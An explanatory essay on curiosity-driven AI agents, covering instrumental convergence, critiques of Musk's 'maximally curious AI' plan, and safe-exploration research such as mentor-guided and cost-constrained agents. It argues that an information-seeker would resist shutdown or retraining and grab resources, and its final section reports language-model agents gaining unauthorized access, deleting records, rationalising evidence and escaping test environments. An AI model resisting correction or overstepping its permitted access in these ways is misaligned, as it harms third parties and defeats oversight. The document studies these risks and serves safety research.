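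Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against building superhuman AI, expect very capable agents to decide what to explore by calculating the value of the information. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the book's online supplement, considers the objection that nobody can estimate the value of some discoveries beforehand. For example, a curious person might dig up an odd patch of dirt for no particular reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from past cases that investigating odd things is sometimes useful, and set aside time for it. The agent might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but examine discolored ground only when that took little effort.

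Such an agent would eventually stop exploring. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It might spend a million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, until further improvements became negligible. It would then turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found. During the first million years, an observer could easily mistake it for an agent that valued discovery for its own sake.

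### Why a capable agent might need the drive anyway

An agent has to know something about the world before it can calculate what information is worth. If it has never found anything by digging, it has little basis for deciding how much to dig. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI modeled on the brain might work, argues in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022) that developers may need to build in a curiosity drive for an agent to become capable at all. This drive creates a safety problem because the agent may satisfy its curiosity at the expense of what people want.

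Suppose a hospital robot gets a reward of 10 for delivering medicine on time and 0.1 for each bit of information it gains. On its way, it passes a storeroom full of unfamiliar equipment. It expects to gain 200 bits by exploring the room, but that would make the delivery late. Exploring would earn it 20 and delivering on time only 10, so it explores. Without the curiosity reward, it would go in only if it expected to find something that helped with deliveries. The designers could cut the rate to 0.01 per bit, but the robot would still choose a late delivery if it expected to gain 2,000 bits from a room.

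Byrnes suggests that developers might be able to switch off the curiosity drive once the agent is intelligent enough to seek information for its other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent might even replace the drive with a calculation on its own, because a calculation wouldn't lead it to waste time on useless puzzles. They say that adding curiosity to an agent that lacks it would be like making a chess grandmaster sentimental about pawns. The grandmaster already protects pawns when that helps to win, and would probably play worse if attached to them.

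Switching off the reward stops training from strengthening the agent's curiosity, but it may not remove interests the agent has already acquired. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake. Timing is also a problem, because an open-ended agent keeps entering environments where it is a beginner again and may still need curiosity. How much it needs probably depends on the environment, as it did in Ali Taïga and colleagues' Atari tests.

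### What an information-seeker would want

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built only to play chess could be dangerous if it were capable enough. It would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess while it is off, and it would try to acquire more resources. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as instrumental convergence, which means that many of the same means are useful for very different final goals. These means include survival, keeping one's present goals, better technology and more resources.

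The argument applies easily to knowledge. Telescopes and particle accelerators need metal and energy, and interpreting the data takes computation. Suppose an agent learns 1 bit a day with its present telescope and could take 20 days to build one that yields 3 bits a day. Over 100 days, the old telescope yields 100 bits and the new one yields 3 × 80 = 240, so a pure information-seeker builds the new one. If the nearest steel is in somebody's roof, the agent's objective gives it no reason to leave the roof alone unless taking the steel would interfere with learning.

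The result depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Building the new telescope increases the total information gathered only over periods longer than 30 days, so an agent that considers one week at a time won't build it. Developers could use short horizons to limit this behavior, although an open-ended agent is supposed to pursue long projects. A short horizon also wouldn't stop the agent from taking a better telescope that somebody had left next door.

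The incentive to build also depends on how much is left to learn. If the sky held only 50 bits, the old telescope would deliver all of them within 50 days, and the agent would gain nothing by building another. The ideal knowledge-seeking agent described earlier can also run out of things to learn, so it might seem harmless in the end.

An agent whose only goal is to gain information has no other use for its resources. Suppose it is almost certain that it has learned everything, and one more search would yield an expected billionth of a bit. An agent that also had a task would go back to it, but a pure information-seeker would carry out the search even if it used up a power station, because a billionth of a bit is more than zero. Its designers could prevent this by penalizing resource use, but that penalty would be a specified reward.

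If an information-seeking agent expects to learn another 1,000 bits, switching it off would prevent it from learning any of them, and retraining it to care only about clean floors might prevent it from learning nearly all of them. It would therefore have a reason to resist both, provided it understood what people were about to do and could stop them.

### From ideal agents to trained ones

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives part of this argument a mathematical form. Suppose a robot can either press a button that switches it off permanently or go through a door to a hall from which it can reach three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states, including being switched off. In 18 of them, the best state lies beyond the door, so the best policy is to stay switched on. The paper proves that, in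 environments with suitable symmetries, the best policy under most reward functions keeps more options open in this way.

The theorem's result is a count of reward functions, but designers don't choose them at random. Six of the 24 orders make shutdown the best choice, so a designer who wanted a robot that switches itself off could use one of those. The theorem's rewards also depend only on the current state, but a curiosity reward depends on what the agent has already seen. The telescope example is a more direct reason to expect an information-seeker to seek resources.

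Keeping options open is also different from taking things from people. A robot that walks through an open door to avoid an off switch has harmed nobody. To predict conflict, we must also assume that people control something useful to the agent or could interfere with it, and that taking the resource or stopping the interference would serve the agent better than cooperating.

The policy that training produces can also differ from the best policy for the reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly addresses this by extending the result to many non-optimal decision rules that would pursue different outcomes if someone changed their settings. The extended result holds for most settings, but it doesn't predict which settings a particular training run will produce.

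The information-seeker in the grid with lava and ice had a reason to survive, but it often died because it couldn't yet predict where it would slide. It couldn't have gathered resources on any scale, so we can't infer from its behavior whether a more capable agent would. An agent with better foresight would avoid the lava, but it would also be better at seeing how it could use more resources, such as steel.

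### Musk's case for a curious AI

Musk, by contrast, argued that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not," as quoted in Scott Alexander's reply, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He preferred relying on curiosity to programming morality into an AI, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried about the "Waluigi effect", the idea that teaching an AI a value also teaches it the opposite value, which it might then switch to.

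Alexander doubts that the effect is a serious problem. OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he never saw the training produce the opposite behavior. If the effect were real, he adds, it would threaten Musk's plan too, because it could produce an AI that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

Musk has kept to the main idea. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said an AI trying to understand the universe would want to see how humanity develops. In July, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that he thought a truth-seeking, curious AI "will foster humanity." According to the translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, he repeated the argument to the biographer Walter Isaacson in October and added that humanity living on several planets would be far more interesting than a universe without people.

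Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control AI once there was a million times more of it than human intelligence. On this view, people's safety would depend on the AI's own values, so it matters a lot whether the argument is right. For curiosity to be enough, people would have to interest the AI more than anything it could do in their place, the AI would have to preserve what interests it, and the people it preserved would have to live well.

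### Whether people are interesting enough

Musk usually argues that Earth is more interesting than Mars because it has people rather than just rocks. The argument is plausible for an agent rewarded for information gain, since people behave in more complicated ways than rocks and take longer to understand.

But a maximizer looks for the best option available, and rocks are not the only alternative to people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, makes this objection in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026). Patel had argued similarly in the interview that people may be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add little. Patel replied that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot, and Mowshowitz asks why an AI that valued variety wouldn't make AIs that differed from one another.

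What counts as interesting also depends on the formula. An agent rewarded for prediction error would prefer a noisy TV to a conversation. Alexander imagines an AI that considers fingerprint formation the most complex thing about people and human food culture simple. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone nutrient sludge. The measures of complexity used in this field don't favor the things that people find interesting about each other.

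One of Musk's own remarks is in tension with his argument. Wilkins (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Common People Are Just NPCs With Limited Dialogue Trees*, reports Musk saying in another interview that many people resemble the scripted background characters in video games. He was talking about conversation, and he said that such people are definitely human. But an information-seeker would soon lose interest in a person who always gives the same answer.

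### Whether it would preserve what interests it

Scientists find fruit flies interesting, but Alexander points out that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies." An AI that wanted to learn about people might dissect a few thousand of them, work out the general principles and then run simulations. Simulations could take less time and fewer resources than waiting for a real society to develop, and the AI could vary the conditions.

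A curious AI could also lose interest in people. Alexander suggests that after studying them for a thousand years, it might learn more by replacing them with intelligent lizards. An agent loses interest in the light switch by the hundredth press for the same reason, although people would hold its interest for much longer.

A capable information-seeker could also compete with people for resources. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because keeping people happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths. The matter and energy that support a city could support laboratories or computers instead. Alexander's AI eventually takes the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

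Musk answered this objection by telling Patel that eliminating humanity would let an AI make only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, and that the AI would lose all the information humanity could still provide. This argument has some merit, because Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. An AI that could use all the rest would gain proportionally very little by taking Earth's portion too.

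An information-maximizer, however, would compare amounts of information, not shares. Suppose it could learn 10 bits a second by watching each of eight billion people, or 80 billion bits a second in total. Suppose also that putting all the Sun's light into other research would yield 10²⁰ bits a second. Earth's portion of that light would then yield about 45 billion bits a second, so the AI should keep the people. If the other research yielded 10²¹ bits a second, Earth's portion would yield about 450 billion, and the AI should not keep them. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But Musk's answer works only if watching people yields more information than Earth's portion of sunlight would yield in other research, and both rates would change as the AI learned more about people and found better uses for energy.

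His answer also describes a late stage, when the AI already has most of the solar system. Earlier, Earth's mines, factories and power stations would be most of what it could reach, and taking them would let it expand much faster.

### Whether the people it kept would live well

Even if an AI kept people because they were interesting, it would have no reason to make them happy. Alexander points out that it might find suffering more interesting than flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. He notes that scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, but have also timed how long rats struggle before they drown. An information-seeker would choose between such experiments based on what it expected to learn.

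Musk's own comparisons give people more reason to expect survival than a good life. When Patel pointed out that people don't try to spread chimpanzees across the universe, Musk replied that people have at least set up protected areas for them. According to TMTPost, he said in the Isaacson interview that a vastly smarter AI probably wouldn't care about us, and might leave people alone as we leave chimpanzees in their habitat. In December, according to a translation in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he told Tablet magazine that a superintelligence would see wars and alliances between countries the way we see chimpanzees fighting and making up, and would take notes. It could take notes on a war without needing to stop it.

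Patel asked whether a reserve was the best that people could hope for. Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilization, and that he would tell it to. In the Tablet interview he also praised the idea of AI maximizing everyone's freedom of action, as long as nobody harms anyone else. Both goals would probably be better for people than curiosity alone, but both specify what should happen to people. The need to add them to curiosity counts against the claim that curiosity is enough.

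### The best defense of the idea

A defender of Musk could begin with Good's theorem. A superintelligence can't know today what it will want to find out in a million years, and if it destroys something it can't rebuild, it can no longer learn anything from it. Human history has happened only once, and every experiment on it changes what comes next. An AI that wanted to know how a civilization develops undisturbed would therefore have a reason to leave ours alone.

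Keeping people around might also take few resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a superintelligence that decides to keep humanity around at all has no reason to do it badly, since it could do it almost perfectly with whatever resources it set aside. Musk told Patel that he was describing probabilities, not certainties, and that an AI whose mission is understanding is more likely to protect people than one without that mission.

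This argument is a reasonable case for caution while the AI still understands people poorly and can't copy them. It weakens as the AI's abilities grow, because the AI can keep its options open by storing enough information to recreate people later, and detailed scans might be enough. An AI that wanted to study a civilization without disturbing it would also not intervene in famines or epidemics.

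If giving people good lives took almost no resources, an AI that cared about them even slightly would do it. An AI that cared only about information would not do it if it could learn just as much by keeping those resources, however small the amount. The low resource requirement is a good argument for giving a curious AI some direct concern for people, rather than relying on curiosity to produce that concern.

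### Training it and taking it back

All of this assumes that developers could produce an AI that is curious in the way they intended. Alexander doubts it, because training rewards behavior, and different motives can produce the same behavior. An AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering lost cities and sending probes to distant moons, might have learned to want knowledge of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it could satisfy that want by emptying the solar system, which would leave nothing there to know. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and stop people from having children because children would complicate what it is studying.

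In 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them well, and the model began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic accusations. Yudkowsky and Soares see this as an early sign of the difficulty. The episode is good evidence that an instruction can have effects its writers didn't want, but weaker evidence about curiosity, because the instruction concerned what Grok should be willing to say, and nobody had trained it on a curiosity reward alone.

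Accurate beliefs wouldn't solve the problem. Patel reminded Musk that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to seek the truth about physics for their work to succeed, and that this didn't improve their governments' aims. Musk answered that such scientists were stuck in a system they couldn't escape. Even so, their example shows that a mind can study the world rigorously while its work serves any end.

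Curiosity is also hard to test in ordinary use. Companies that use instruction-following AI systems for office work learn a lot about those systems and can correct them as they become more capable. Alexander can't see how a maximally curious AI would help with office work, so developers would get less of this practice before the stakes were high. They might also want a moderately intelligent AI to help make the next one safe, but a curious one might prefer to study something else, such as insects.

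His last objection is that an owner who starts by making curiosity an AI's final goal can't count on being able to stop it, because an order to stop would be another obstacle to its learning. If the AI's goal is instead to follow orders, the owner can order it to be curious, see what happens, and tell it to stop if it begins cutting people open.

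## Exploration that cannot be undone

Ordering an agent to stop is useful only while the damage can still be repaired. Most of the curious agents described so far could do no lasting damage because they ran in games and simulations that reset after every disaster.

### Why games hide the problem

An agent that falls into a pit in a video game goes back to the start of the level. For the curiosity-driven Atari agents of Burda and colleagues, the only drawback of dying was replaying a familiar opening. When dying has no worse consequence, an agent can die thousands of times while it learns.

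An environment is ergodic if an agent that acts suitably can get from any state to any other with probability 1, so every mistake is recoverable. A game that restarts is ergodic in this sense, but an apartment isn't. A robot can mop up water it spills, but a full bath is a trap, because a robot that drives into it may never drive again. Breaking a vase is also irreversible, even though the robot is unharmed, because the robot can't make the vase whole again.

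Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that much of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, meaning that every mistake is recoverable, and so rules out danger by assumption. An algorithm that relies on this assumption can fail catastrophically when it is wrong. Many algorithms that rely on other simplifying assumptions, such as that noise follows a bell curve, fail only slightly when those assumptions are a little wrong.

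An agent can't learn about fatal mistakes by making them, either. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves that the longer the ideal agent AIXI survives, the closer its estimate of the chance of dying on its present course gets to zero, whatever the true chance is. Suppose a robot thinks a staircase is equally likely to be harmless or to have a 1% chance of destroying the robot on each descent. After 100 safe descents, the robot's estimate of the probability that the staircase is dangerous has dropped from 50% to 27%, and after 500 it is below 1%. Every robot that survives 500 descents will believe this, even if the staircase is dangerous and has destroyed most of the others.

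### Why an agent that must be optimal everywhere tries everything

Despite its title, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's paper proves its theorem about agents that maximize a specified reward, not about agents driven only by curiosity. The rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let V* be the average future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the best possible policy could expect from the agent's present position, and V the average that the agent's own policy can expect. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

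V* − V → 0

with probability 1 in every computable world, meaning every world that a program could describe.

This standard is lenient in one way, because it compares policies from the agent's current situation. An agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. But the agent has to meet the standard in every computable world, including very strange ones.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the true world never offers nearly perfect rewards forever. If it did, the agent could safely stop exploring.

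Suppose a cleaning robot earns about 0.6 per step and has turned a sealed valve six times with no benefit. Imagine a second world that is identical to the real one until the seventh turn, after which every reward is 1 forever. A program could describe that world, so the robot has to become optimal there too. If the robot never turns the valve again in the real world, it will never do so in the second world either, because its experiences in the two will be identical. In the second world it will then keep earning about 0.6 per step when one more turn would raise that to 1, so it will never become optimal. The robot therefore has to turn the valve a seventh time, and the same argument then applies to the eighth.

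Cohen and colleagues prove in general that an asymptotically optimal agent will try any behavior that a program can describe, and will do so infinitely often in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up. The behavior can last any number of steps.

Some of those behaviors are dangerous. If each attempt at one of them destroys the robot with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, that bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. The number of attempts has no limit, so the robot is eventually destroyed with probability 1.

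The agent avoids destroying itself only if the opportunities to do so stop arising, perhaps because somebody has locked the robot in an empty room. The researchers call this incapacitation and compare it to a mental hospital, where even a pen counts as a means of self-destruction. In the real world, an agent with no way to destroy itself is also unable to do much else.

The proof applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. For example, a fire that burns down the building will either happen or become something the agent can no longer cause.

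The theorem gives no time frame. An agent could wait a million years between attempts, so the theorem can't be used to predict what a robot will do in a ten-year working life. Designers can also avoid the conclusion by using an agent, such as AIXI, that isn't guaranteed to be optimal in every world. For example, suppose one button always pays 0.5, and another pays nothing until some unknown moment, after which it always pays 1. The agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the moment will never come and a 25% chance that it already has. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second button at the start is worth at least 0.59, compared with 0.5 for staying with the first, so the agent tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and still gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the button will never pay. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries the button again.

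An agent that hasn't tried an action may be missing a large reward. One of the researchers recalls a similar worry from childhood, wondering whether they could fly if they jumped from high enough, which they could only find out by jumping.

### What carries over to pure curiosity

The proof doesn't work for an agent that seeks only information, because such an agent places no value on the hypothetical endless reward. The claim that the seventh turn of the valve brings reward forever is just another hypothesis to it, worth testing only for the information it expects to gain. If the agent started with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can lose interest in the valve after a few turns.

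It does cover Inq, the reward-seeker from Cohen and colleagues' earlier paper, which sometimes goes on expeditions planned for information gain. Those expeditions lead Inq into traps, and a pure information-seeker explores this way all the time.

An information-seeker can also come to harm within a finite number of attempts. Suppose it faces 300 unfamiliar actions, each with a 1% chance of being fatal in a way it can't foresee. If it tries each once, it has about a 5% chance of surviving.

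The ideal knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it can foresee, but only because dying would stop it from learning. Suppose it expects to learn B bits from everything else it might do. An action with probability p of killing it then reduces that by pB bits on average. If B is 1,000 and p is 1%, the agent will take the risk for anything that teaches it more than 10 bits and can't wait until later. As it learns and less remains to be discovered, it will take the same risk for less information. Once only 100 bits remain elsewhere, anything over 1 bit is enough.

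A small change to the reward can remove even this caution. Martin and colleagues treat death as a state in which the agent earns 0 forever. They show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative, but seeks it if they are always negative. Expected information gain is never negative, but the total reward can be if the designers subtract 0.1 per step for electricity. Once the agent has nothing left to learn, every further step earns −0.1 while death earns 0, so its best option is to destroy itself.

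All of these calculations assign a value to the agent's own survival. If a risky experiment burned down the house while the agent watched from the garden, the agent would count as a loss only the information it could no longer get from the house.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It maximizes a specified reward according to its current beliefs, but at some steps it lets a mentor, who could be a person, choose the action. By observing what happens, it learns about both the world and the mentor's habits.

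The difficult part is deciding when to ask. Mentee works out how much it would expect to learn if the mentor took over for m steps. Its probability of handing over the next action is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m + 1)) × min(1, ηV/m),

where V is the expected information gain from m steps of mentoring and η sets how readily the agent asks. The sum covers every length m and, for each length, every stretch that could have begun within the last m steps. With η at 0.1, a single step that should teach 10 bits adds 1/2 to the probability, while one that should teach 1 bit adds 1/20.

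Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. Provably, its probability of asking falls to zero and its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. It can do better than the mentor because it plans with everything it has learned.

They tested Mentee in 10 × 10 grids with hidden reward dispensers and traps that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor, and more than Inq and two other agents that explored for themselves. Those three explored until they fell into traps, while Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps. The comparison favors Mentee, because only Mentee could ask a mentor who knew where the traps were. But it shows that a mentor whose only skill is avoiding danger can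 be enough.

Mentee can still destroy itself by acting on its own beliefs when they are wrong. Cohen and colleagues say that if the mentor could always recognize dangerous actions, it would be better to let the mentor veto them. But they worry that people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think to try them, and that people might not see the danger if an agent began one.

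In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) have since proved a related result for an agent that also transfers what it learns between similar situations. As the agent keeps running, the rates at which it asks for help and loses reward both approach zero, even though it is never reset.

Mentee uses information gain to determine when to ask its mentor, who then chooses what to try. Curiosity still guides the learning, but the mentor judges what is too dangerous.

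### Exploring only where the agent is confident

Robotics researchers often have no mentor who can intervene 60 times a second, so they give the robot a cost function, which scores harm separately from reward, and a limit on the total expected cost of an episode. The robot has to stay within this limit while it is still learning.

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*, combine this with something close to pure curiosity. Their agent keeps a set of models of its environment that fit the data so far. A policy π counts as safe only if

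J(π, f) ≤ d for every plausible model f,

where J is the expected total cost. Among the safe policies, the agent chooses the one that should take it through the situations its model is least sure about. It is therefore pessimistic about safety and optimistic about what it might learn. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to a specified reward.

Suppose a warehouse cart is learning to brake near the edge of a loading dock, and its data are consistent with any braking distance between 0.2 and 0.8 meters. Braking 1 meter from the edge is safe in every plausible model, but braking at 0.5 meters is unsafe in some. The cart brakes at 1 meter and stops after about 0.3, which narrows the range to between 0.25 and 0.35. Braking at 0.5 meters now counts as safe, although the cart has never tried it.

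As and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent respects the limit in every episode and ends with a policy close to the best it can reach without breaking the limit. It cannot reach a better policy that lies beyond an unsafe region. In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent explored for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalty. A version that relied on its average prediction broke the limit, as did an agent that explored without one. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward.

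The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know the cost function and start with at least one safe policy, and the environment must respond smoothly to its actions. In harder tasks with camera images, the agent was not penalized for unsafe behavior during its first 200,000 steps. After that, it still broke the limit, but much less often than rival methods did.

Later methods tend to give curiosity a smaller role. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) argues that a phase of pure exploration wastes effort and allows arbitrarily poor performance while it lasts. Its agent, SOOPER, adds a bonus for uncertainty to a specified reward and keeps a cautious policy as a backup. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 4, it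 takes the action if the forecast is 5 and switches to the cautious policy if the forecast is 7. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tires, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and stayed within the limit throughout training.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that reduces uncertainty only where it matters for the reward, and returns to a known safe set if it finds nothing informative. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) require a minimum amount of learning from an agent that otherwise pursues its reward. The agent seeks extra information only when it would learn too little from its preferred policy. Starting from recorded driving data, it also stayed within its limit on a real race car.

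These methods mostly limit expected cost, which works better for minor damage than for irreversible accidents. If a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.1, the robot may collide in one episode out of ten. If the accident is a fatal fall from the dock, the same limit gives the cart only a 12% chance of surviving 20 episodes. Designers could lower the limit, but fewer policies would then count as safe and the agent would learn more slowly. Both Wendl and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues also leave learning without resets to future work, so somebody still has to put the race car back at the start.

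### Whether the limits bring specified values back

A cost function is a score that people define in advance to mark which outcomes are bad, so an agent that uses one still relies on specified values. But people have to specify less than they would with a full reward. ActSafe's first phase needs no description of a good outcome, and the same ban on collisions could serve a robot that delivers medicine and one that explores a mine.

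A limit also prevents trades that a penalty inside the reward would allow. If a hospital robot can earn 20 points by exploring a storeroom and loses 5 for blocking a fire exit, it will block the exit. A limit on blocked exits rules out that trade, however much the robot would learn.

The weakness is that any list of costs can leave something out. A robot that has to avoid collisions will still run a noisy experiment beside a sleeping toddler if nobody listed noise as a cost. Curiosity makes this worse because it leads the agent into situations that are new to it and quite possibly to its designers.

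Designers could try to avoid the list by allowing only reversible actions. Cohen and colleagues mention earlier work on agents that act only when they can probably return to their current state. An agent could estimate its chance of returning from its own observations, with no description of vases or toddlers, so this looks like a safety rule that doesn't require specified values.

A rule against irreversible actions still needs somebody to decide which differences between states matter. Taken literally, it forbids almost everything, since every action drains the battery and wears down a wheel. It would stop a robot from cracking an egg for an omelette its owner had asked for, but would let it lock someone in a bathroom for an afternoon, provided the door opened afterwards. To get these cases right, the designers would have to specify that eggs and worn wheels don't matter much and that a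 person's lost afternoon does.

If an agent can learn its values by following a mentor's behavior, designers don't have to write them down as a formula, but the values still don't come from curiosity. The strongest argument for these methods is that they require much less work from designers than specifying a complete reward would. They don't show that a curious agent could work out for itself which experiments to avoid.

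### Agents that reached outside their tests

Language-model agents have already taken real-world actions that nobody could simply undo. In the documented cases, the agents were pursuing assigned tasks rather than acting out of curiosity. The cases therefore can't establish how often a curious agent would do the same, but they show how an agent behaves when it misjudges whether its actions can be undone.

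*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) analyzes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

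Anthropic identified recklessness in pursuit of the task and a tendency to read evidence in whatever way allowed the work to continue. It found no goals beyond the exercises and no attempt to hide what had happened. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the package, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers showed the same evidence to copies without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognize a real system. Making the evidence clearer in reruns barely changed what the model did, and the model stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

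The guarantees of the safety methods used in robotics hold only if the true world is among the agent's plausible models. An agent loses that protection if it dismisses signs of danger whenever they get in the way of its work. A curious agent could have the same bias if taking the danger seriously would mean giving up an interesting experiment.

A faulty connection doesn't explain every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions in a separate test where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Even the agents on the island, which had no task, sometimes looked outside their world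 in early runs.

Anthropic has since rebuilt parts of the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. The test therefore can't show how they would behave if they believed the damage would be permanent.
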